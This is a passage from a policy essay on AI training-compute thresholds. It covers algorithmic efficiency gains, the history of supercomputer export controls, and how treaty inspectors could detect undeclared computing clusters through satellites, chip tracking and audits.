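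The fastest of these rates comes from models that people actually use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests into a single capability score, which rises with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). For Meta's first LLaMA family, k is 0.18 and Δb is 0.30, which gives a factor of about 5. The paper's other estimates range from 4 to 8, depending on the model family and on whether the comparison follows the most capable models or the most efficient methods. The confidence intervals are wide, and one runs from no gain to a tenfold gain. The result is also sensitive to k, because the less extra computation contributes, the more of the observed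 progress better methods must explain.

### What these rates do to a fixed threshold

If the yearly gain is g, the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold in 1 / log10(g) years.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Time to fall tenfold | Operations needed in three years for what takes 10^26 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | Patel and Han, small models | 3.6 years | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
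| 5× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first LLaMA family | 1.4 years | 8 × 10^23 |
| 8× | Highest estimate in the same paper | 1.1 years | 2 × 10^23 |
| 10× | Illustration | 1 year | 10^23 |

Patel and Han's measurement, the newest in the table, shows the slowest rate, but their models used ten million times less training compute than a 10^26 run, so the fivefold rate is probably a better guide for large models. At MIRI's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year, the required compute would fall tenfold in seven to ten months.

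If the compute needed for a given ability falls fivefold a year, a legislature would have to cut its threshold tenfold about every 17 months to keep covering the same abilities. California's yearly review could keep up if legislators acted on it each time. South Korea can change its threshold by decree. Keeping up would be much harder under a treaty that needs the agreement of both Washington and Beijing.

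The Claude disclosure also reduces the safety margin in MIRI's draft, which bans training runs above 10^24 operations. MIRI compared that limit with the largest runs of 2025, which were about 500 times as large. A leading model trained with just under 10^26 operations used less than 100 times the limit. Some of the difference is due to a year having passed, for which MIRI had already allowed a factor of three. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a run at the limit could match such a model in a little over four years. If they improved fivefold a year, it would take less than three.

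The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow improvements in training methods, and a cap on the size of runs may slow them too. If many improvements help only in very large runs, the cap removes part of their benefit, and methods for training below 10^24 operations would improve more slowly than the historical averages imply. This is an advantage of a low cap over a high one, although nobody has measured how large it is at that scale.

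The rates in the table may also be too low for a developer who is catching up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out distilled models because the compute used in their final training run doesn't reflect where their abilities came from. A developer trying to build a strong model below a threshold would have good reason to use distillation.

### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unpublished sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these losses for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the losses over time, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast.

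Under scaling laws, steady growth in computation should reduce loss by less and less. If loss suddenly starts falling faster, that suggests a jump in the size of the runs, better methods or both. The loss curve alone doesn't show which, so it gives no yearly rate to add to the table.

The break may also reflect OpenAI's own circumstances more than a change across the field. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems early in 2026, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then used computing capacity it had already built up. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim that it is certain.

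The measurement is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. OpenAI admits that the code sample is small. Two broader measures of capability show no similar break. In a research note of 5 December, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested that this may be because models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer, which loss doesn't reflect.

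If gw is right, the episode still shows a problem for anyone revising a threshold. Improvements can accumulate for two years without showing up in a finished model, then all take effect within months. A body that lowered its threshold in line with the previous year's progress would have been much too late in 2026. The risk could be greater under a treaty that stops large runs, because inspectors would have no new large models from which to judge the effect of improved methods.

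### Post-training, reasoning and distillation

OpenAI's figures also show how much a model can improve with hardly any change in pre-training loss. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers measure this loss before reinforcement learning, so it can't reflect what a model learns in that stage. Labs are now discussing separate limits based on loss. The figures below for four OpenAI models appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article.

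| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o, had a clearly lower loss, and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Claude shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

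Both the European and the Californian rules count the compute used for reinforcement learning toward their thresholds, but an operation used for reinforcement learning may add far more capability than one used for pre-training. DeepSeek turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 with about a fifth of V3's original compute. Two models with the same total compute can therefore differ greatly in capability, depending on how their developers divided it between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

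The effect varies by task. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated*, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures at about the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length. Progress on the fourth, a set of unusual programming problems, did not speed up. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

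Computation used to run a model after training doesn't count towards any training threshold. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each token takes about two operations per active parameter. With 100 billion active parameters, an answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 200 times as much computation. By Aguirre's upper estimate, o3 used 10^22 operations on a single puzzle, so a thousand puzzles would take as much computation as a training run at the EU threshold. A model's capability therefore depends partly on how much computation its user is willing to pay for, which nobody knows when the model is trained.

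A developer can also use the computation spent running one model to help train another. A model produces better answers when it reasons for a long time, and a second model can learn to give those answers more directly, a process called distillation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of given quality has fallen about threefold a year. As the largest models improve, the small models that learn from them also improve, without much extra training of their own.

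### Hooker's criticism and the replies

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made several of these points in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the thresholds governments had written were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. Small models were increasingly beating much larger ones, and better data, fine-tuning and extra computation when a model is used could raise performance with little or no change in training compute. Because nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which scale, she saw no good reason to expect danger to begin at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Hooker recommended thresholds that move with the distribution of new models, combined with other measures of risk.

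Supporters of thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler, accept most of the premises but reply that a first filter only needs to be easy to apply and roughly right, because evaluations will correct its mistakes.

The reply addresses only one of the two possible kinds of mistake. Evaluations can clear a harmless model that the filter selects, but they can't catch a dangerous one that it misses, because nobody sends that model for evaluation. The threshold therefore has to be low enough that the filter misses very few dangerous models. Hooker's prediction was right about the 10^26 threshold, which now misses several of the best models from one of the leading companies, a serious failure for a rule meant to identify frontier models.

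Her own remedy, a threshold that follows the largest runs, would not have prevented it. Such a threshold rises as companies spend more, so it exempts ordinary models but still misses efficient ones. It would need the other measures of risk that she wanted to combine with it. McCandlish similarly wants rules to consider a model's capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single run, though he still regards computation as an important foundation of AI development.

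### Dangerous models below the line and harmless ones above it

A compute threshold can fail by leaving out a dangerous model or by including harmless ones. For a law that requires reports, including a harmless model only adds some paperwork for its developer and takes some of the regulator's time. Leaving out a dangerous one is much worse, because the government doesn't learn what the law was meant to reveal. Legislators can easily reduce this risk by setting a low threshold, and they can exempt small companies separately. How low the threshold can go depends on how many reports the regulator can handle. Based on Epoch AI's counts, a threshold of 10^25 operations appears to have covered a few dozen models in 2025, and one of 10^23 at least 201, which is a lot for a small office to review.

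For a treaty that bans training above a compute threshold, allowing a dangerous model is again worse than banning a harmless one, if the drafters are right about the danger. They want to prevent a catastrophe that a single model could cause, so a treaty that allowed that model would fail even if it stopped every run above the threshold. But catching harmless models matters far more here than in a reporting law, because nobody may build these useful systems, and governments that see many such losses may refuse to join or may leave. Lowering the threshold allows fewer dangerous models but bans more harmless ones, and no later evaluation corrects either error.

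The treaty drafts by Aguirre and ControlAI would cap training at 10^27 operations. This would permit a model trained with ten times the compute of the Claude models below 10^26, so the caps offer little protection if such models are dangerous or soon will be. The 10^24 limits in the drafts by Miotti and MIRI would probably have banned all the leading Claude models, along with many older models that have done no comparable harm.

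How much the disclosure weakens a ban depends on which models are dangerous. backslashN calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that verify compute, such as Plan A. That proposal would make new training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter adds that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov is less worried. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods of 2026 are three times as efficient, a model of that level would still take 10^26, or about three months on 32,000 H100s. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered would need about 500 years at the same utilisation.

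## Export controls on supercomputers, an earlier computing threshold

Western governments restricted exports of fast computers long before anyone proposed a compute threshold for AI. Companies needed a licence to sell a machine above a certain speed to countries such as the Soviet Union and, later, Russia and China, which might use it to design nuclear weapons or break codes. The threshold applied to operations per second rather than total operations, so a buyer with a slower machine could often do the same calculation by running it for longer. The United States revised the threshold more than ten times between 1992 and 2023, always upwards.

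### CoCom and Wassenaar

Western states coordinated their controls through CoCom, a committee founded in Paris in 1949 to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, explains that CoCom's members kept a common list of goods and could block each other's sales. CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to target.

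The United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, also agreed in 1984 to coordinate sales to countries outside the Soviet bloc. In 1993 the United States raised the threshold under that agreement to 2,000 million operations per second without waiting for Japan. Japan protested and raised its own threshold only to 1,500 million, so the two allies ended up with different limits.

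CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, had 42 members by 2023, including Russia. They meet every December to revise common lists of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Any change needs consensus, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012), a notice from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security that put Wassenaar decisions into American law. Wassenaar is much weaker than CoCom was, because each member decides for itself whether to license a sale and may sell a product that another member has refused to sell.

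### Two measures of speed

The first American measure, Composite Theoretical Performance, measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips perform in large numbers for video and sound, and so overstated some machines' performance on scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast data could reach the processor. A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded in 1995 that MTOPS had become a poor basis for export controls, but the United States kept using it for another eleven years.

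Its replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications of 64-bit or longer floating-point numbers:

APP = sum over all processors of (operations per cycle × clock rate × weight)

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other kind. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second. For a small machine with two ordinary processors, each doing 8 operations per cycle at 2.5 billion cycles a second, the sum is

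2 × 8 × (2.5 × 10^9) × 0.3 = 1.2 × 10^10 operations per second = 0.012 WT

A machine with two vector processors of the same speed would have an APP of 0.036 WT. Under the first APP threshold of 0.75 WT, a company could sell a machine with up to 125 of the ordinary processors without a licence, but only up to 41 of the vector processors.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) calls the 0.3 weight a rough approximation of how vector and ordinary processors compared on a range of real programs. The weights also had a practical purpose, since anyone could buy ordinary processors, but governments could still control vector supercomputers, which were specialised products that a few companies built to order.

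Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) would be a bad measure for AI training because a chip that can't do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, however fast it is, and AI training mostly uses shorter numbers. The United States has controlled advanced AI chips under separate rules since October 2022, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes.

### Why the threshold kept rising

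From 1996, the American rules sorted countries into four tiers. The table shows the threshold for tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. The figures for 1992 and 1994 are general thresholds that predate the tiers. Dates up to 2002 are mostly announcement dates, and later ones are the dates the rules took effect.

| Date | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
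| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT |
| June 2011 | 1.5 WT |
| September 2016 | 12.5 WT (previously 8.0) |
| March 2023 | 70 WT (previously 29) |

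The threshold doubled about once a year until 2002, and about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2023. It rose mainly because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. A typical new desktop computer in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many office computers would have needed an export licence under the 1996 rules.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) attributes the increase to 28,000 MTOPS to "continuing technological advancement". *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), reports that officials set the threshold just above the 26,000 MTOPS rating of eight-processor machines, which manufacturers expected to sell in large numbers by early 2001.

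Officials used the same method two decades later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that servers with 32 processors, which banks, hospitals and other businesses wanted for their databases, were close to the 29 WT threshold and would probably pass it with the next generation of chips. Wassenaar's members chose 70 WT to leave room for "a few years' growth". A notice in the Federal Register (2011) describes a similar aim for the 2011 increase, which was to free older computers from control while keeping the leading ones restricted. The bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) includes the 2016 increase, from 8.0 to 12.5 WT, among dozens of routine changes to the control lists.

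Buyers could also assemble a fast computer from slow ones. By May 1999, people had linked freely available machines into clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold the government set the following year. One research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had built a cluster from parts such as personal computers. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective because no licence rule covered the parts.

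US government officials disagreed about whether clusters could fully replace supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer maker's software did automatically. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 found that clusters did not match the capabilities of a single large machine. The State Department, however, thought that clusters had made the controls unworkable. Officials largely accepted that view in 2006, when they chose a threshold of 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary processors already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers.

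### How officials justified the numbers

A 1997 law required the president to send Congress a report justifying each increase in the threshold. The report had to cover the availability of comparable machines from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO reviewed several of these reports and found them all inadequate.

The August 2000 report discussed 22 military applications, although a study for the government had listed 172 that people had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of those, 47 had run on machines between the old civilian threshold of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one. The report didn't assess how unrestricted sales of such machines to China or Russia would affect the United States.

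GAO next examined the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. The justification for it relied on a forecast from the computer industry, which had asked for the change. Companies said that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002, and the president's report named ten firms that would make them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten, Unisys, was making them in May 2002. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some did not plan to make them. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign supply because, they said, industry had made its case informally.

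GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that GAO could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT) over the other values they considered, because nobody had recorded the steps. The government had relied on the public list of the 500 fastest computers, whose owners report their own results. Since 2002 it had licensed 29 computers for export under strict conditions, and the new threshold lifted those conditions for all but one.

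Commerce replied that experts everywhere trusted the list and that the list was consistent with the Defense Department's own tests. Defense said assessing every military use was impractical because there were so many and the technology changed so fast. GAO accepted that computing moved quickly, but pointed out that a machine too old to interest the American government might still be valuable to another country's weapons programme. GAO had already suggested that Congress consider requiring the executive branch to comply with the law before changing the threshold again. It later closed that suggestion as not implemented.

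These findings show that officials focused on what they could still control and hardly considered what a given speed made possible. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. From 1994 a company could export a machine of that speed without a licence, although it was as useful for designing aircraft as before. The findings don't prove that the thresholds were too high, because the industry's forecast for 2002 may only have been premature, and a lower threshold would not have stopped anyone from building a cluster.

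### Why a threshold for dangerous AI would have to fall

The export controls were meant to preserve a US lead. Officials could stop restricting slower computers as they became common and still serve that purpose, because the United States would have newer, faster computers than the ones China could buy. The EU's threshold, which is meant to follow the most advanced AI models, has a similar logic.

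A treaty meant to stop a dangerous capability can't keep raising its threshold in this way. If models trained with 10^24 operations are dangerous, they stay dangerous when thousands of companies can afford to train them. The threshold also has to fall as better methods produce the same capability with less computation, even as computation gets cheaper. If better methods cut the computation needed to a third each year and the price of computation halved every two years, the cost of a training run at the threshold would fall from about $1.25 million to about $70,000 in two years.

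Manufacturers lobbied to raise the supercomputer threshold because each increase gave them new customers and had no downside for them. Lowering an AI threshold would extend the rules to companies and universities that had been exempt, so they would have good reason to oppose it.

Governments would also find it harder to agree on lowering a threshold than on raising one. In 2002 the United States raised its computer threshold without the consensus of the other Wassenaar members, and American companies could benefit immediately. State Department officials worried that this would make later agreements harder. A country that lowered an AI threshold alone would restrict its own developers but not those elsewhere, so the change would have little effect unless the other leading countries lowered theirs too.

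The threshold increases that Wassenaar's members approved in December 2009, 2015 and 2021 took effect in the United States 18, 9 and 15 months later, partly because the president had to report to Congress 60 days in advance. Some companies lost sales because of such delays, but a delay in lowering an AI threshold would leave dangerous training legal in the meantime. One estimate for large models suggests that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability fivefold a year. At that rate, it would fall more than sevenfold during a 15-month delay.

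Violations of a training compute threshold would also be harder to reverse than violations of the supercomputer controls, because a government that discovers an illegal AI model may be too late to recover every copy. An inspector can find a large computer and have it removed. In the 1990s Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, but moved them to a civilian computing centre after two years of negotiations. China returned an American computer that had reached a military research institute.

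The hardware for the largest AI training runs is easier to control than personal computers were. These runs need specialised chips, most of them made by TSMC, whereas the clusters of 1999 used parts that anyone could buy. This advantage for AI treaties shrinks as the threshold falls. If ordinary computers could reach the threshold, inspectors would face the problem that GAO described in 2000.

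## Detecting undeclared computing clusters

The threshold in a treaty also determines how small a cluster inspectors have to be able to find. Suppose a ban has to hold against someone willing to train for a whole year. Inspectors must then know about every cluster that could reach the threshold in that time, and the smallest such cluster has

number of chips = threshold / (peak speed per chip × utilisation × time)

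An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.26 × 10^22 operations in a year. To reach 10^27 FLOP, where Aguirre and ControlAI would ban training, a violator would need about 79,000 of them. To reach MIRI's limit of 10^24, 79 would be enough, and they would cost about $2.5 million. (MIRI's draft makes governments register anything above 16 H100s, because it assumes faster arithmetic and plans for longer runs.)

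### Where enforcement breaks down first

Koopmanschap and Barten compared how well eight proposals could be enforced as the compute threshold falls. Four are plans that set their own thresholds (the Pause Button, MIRI's draft, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan), and the other four are studies of verification methods. They sort the proposed measures by whether they keep declared sites within the rules, track new chips as factories make them, or find existing undeclared chips. For each of these three tasks, they look for the "enforcement breaking point", the threshold at which the measures stop working.

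Declared sites are the easiest to monitor. Inspectors could have constant access, cameras and power measurements, and could require any chips they couldn't monitor to be switched off, as in MIRI's draft. This works equally well for a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, though the cost grows with the number of sites. New chips are also relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, three firms make the high-speed memory, and TSMC makes almost all the processors.

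Undeclared clusters become harder to find as the threshold falls, because the sites that matter are smaller, far more numerous and more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail first, and that existing proposals give it less attention than the supervision of declared sites. Their tables list no measure for finding hidden sites in either Aguirre's plan or the Pause Button. The omission matters less for Aguirre's plan, which bans training from 10^27 FLOP, than for the Pause Button, whose threshold of 10^25 FLOP could be exceeded by about 800 H100s within a year.

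### What satellites can find

The table lists Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates for sites that nobody is trying to hide. It also shows how long each site would need for a training run, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

| H100s | Power | Detection by satellite | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly reliable | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
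| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinguishing sign | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |

Satellites can find nearly every site that could break a ban on training above 10^26 FLOP in a year or less, but they would miss sites that could break a 10^24 FLOP ban in a month.

The 10 MW limit comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. It detected every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence for a limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

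A 10 MW site gives off so much heat that it normally needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, yet its chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building stands out. A 1 MW site uses the same kind of cooling equipment as many ordinary buildings.

Some large data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how its researchers map data centres, gives the example of Amazon's standard design, which can house tens of thousands of chips. The researchers therefore also look for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

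Satellites reveal heat and power equipment, so the amount of computation that fits below the detection limit depends on how efficient the chips are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 MW, or about 4,800 H100s per 10 MW. Figures in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* imply about 12,400 per 10 MW at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. As chips become more efficient, the lowest threshold that a treaty can enforce using satellites rises, but better training methods mean that the treaty needs a lower one.

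Electricity records can narrow the search, but a steady load of 10 MW may belong to a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. The number of candidates also rises steeply when the search includes smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at about 500, few enough to visit one by one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Both figures come from a 2023 study, so the true numbers are probably higher now.

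This assumes that the owner isn't hiding anything. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could not rule out even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Human sources then become more important. Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest examining their suppliers' records. Governments would also use their spies. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that intelligence agencies have found undeclared nuclear sites for the International Atomic Energy Agency to investigate. But a small site leaves fewer traces because it employs few people and buys little equipment.

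Nuclear negotiators once faced a similar limit. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to how many inspections a year each side would allow on its territory. Inspections mattered because instruments abroad could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but left underground tests legal.

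An AI treaty could follow that example and ban only training runs large enough for outsiders to detect, which currently means a threshold of about 10^26 FLOP. This would suit drafters who think the danger lies well above that threshold, but it would allow the much smaller runs that MIRI fears could be dangerous.

### Chips without a known location

Inspectors can also start by tracing who bought AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who has bought the world's supply, using company accounts, analysts' research and press reports. In the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents (which Koopmanschap and Barten call chips) to named companies. Another 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners, and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

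Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s working together would reach 10^27 FLOP in a month, but the bound is very loose. A site of that size, drawing about 1,000 MW, would be hard to overlook, but the same chips could also make up a hundred clusters of 10,000.

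Knowing who bought a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI had located only 15% of the 20.2 million. That outdated percentage comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which in November 2025 covered 13 American sites with 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, coverage had reached 44% across 86 sites by September 2026. By 3 December it was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

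Epoch AI, a research group with no inspection powers, has located nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity, mainly from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Governments with access to sales records and electricity bills should be able to do better. But most of the sites it found are in the United States, where companies publish permits and announce their plans. Epoch AI also warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant share, and its figures for Chinese owners leave out smuggled chips.

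### Checking a declared total

At a known site, inspectors need to establish how the chips were used. Suppose a developer with 10,000 H100s declares a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run should take about six days. If the site's chip records and electricity meter show 30 days at full load, the chips could have performed about 10^25 operations, and the developer has to account for the other 24 days.

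The developer might say that the chips were answering customers' questions, and electricity meter readings can't show whether that is true. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips and rates power data as good enough only for coarse detection. Cloud companies' billing records are also usable now, but each company's records cover only its own customers. Software that analyzes power, network traffic and chip activity together has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators trying to evade detection.

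Inspectors can learn more by repeating parts of the run. The developer hands over the code, the data and a series of checkpoints. An inspector picks a stretch between two checkpoints at random, runs the declared training again on trusted chips and compares the result with the second checkpoint. If the developer has falsified a tenth of the stretches, the chance that a check of 30 will include at least one of them is

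1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

If the run consists of 1,000 equal stretches, this check requires 3% as much computation as the original run. It can confirm the declared run, but it can't detect a second run that the developer didn't declare. To rule out a second run, inspectors would have to account for all the other work the chips did.

A small error in those accounts can conceal a very large training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that thorough audits could keep the error in a company's records of chip use to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. A company with a million H100s performs about 1.3 × 10^28 operations a year at 40% utilisation, and 6% of that is 7.6 × 10^26. Even thorough audits therefore could not rule out a run several times the American and South Korean threshold.

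Chips that kept a secure count of their own operations would help. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. He cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

*Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes a simpler rule, under which chips may run approved models but may not train any. Inspectors would only have to detect training, which is arguably easier than measuring how much has taken place, but developers would lose the training that a FLOP threshold allows. If a treaty paused training today, they might also lose the ability to run models. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, concludes that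 the tools are not ready and that such a treaty would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors who work alongside a company's staff, question them and examine the hardware could make it extremely difficult to carry out an unapproved run unnoticed. This seems plausible for a long run that occupies much of a site, but less so for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which a large site can finish within hours.

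Existing laws don't involve any of these checks. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States under Biden's order and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures reported by developers. None had an independent technical way to verify those figures or discover undisclosed runs. Outsiders learned only from a co-founder of Anthropic that most of the 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

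Self-reporting may be tolerable for a domestic law with light duties, because a company that lies to its own government risks fines and exposure by its employees. A government that suspects a rival state of cheating can't count on fines or whistleblowers. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the general point that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

### Tracking chips to reduce the need to search

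In the LessWrong discussion of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, one reader objected that governments would keep inspectors out of their classified sites. Another replied that chip controls could prevent secret sites from ever holding enough chips to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins.

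Under the proposed system, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation. Members would normally refuse to transfer chips outside the system and would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. According to the United Nations brief, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could monitor most of the supply at a few sites.

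The remaining share is harder to account for, because much of China's supply comes from Huawei, and estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production by Bloomberg and the research firm SemiAnalysis differ by 50%. If inspectors don't know how many chips a factory made, they can't tell how many are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each country enforces the rules at home, and leave open how the United States and China would check each other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a joint paper by researchers from both countries and elsewhere, discusses several approaches to that problem but says that practical arrangements acceptable to both sides need more research and testing.

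Tracking would also have to be extremely thorough. Plan A, the proposal for a joint American and Chinese regime, aims to track 98.5% of chips, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). Epoch AI counted 20.2 million H100-equivalents, so the untracked 1.5% would be about 300,000. In a single cluster, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than ten days. They would more likely be scattered among many owners, and the treaty's success would depend on keeping them scattered.

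Plan A allows one to two years to develop the verification technology and assumes that governments have about ten years before anyone can build large amounts of untraceable computing capacity. Ansari is less confident about the timing. If secure counters take up to eight years to develop and spread, chip production may be less concentrated by then, which would make chips harder to track.

Tracking new chips also cannot account for those that companies have already sold. Gaps in the initial count of these chips matter more when the threshold is lower. Five thousand H100s that inspectors missed would need about 16 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but less than a week to reach 10^24.

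## Proposals to limit something other than training operations

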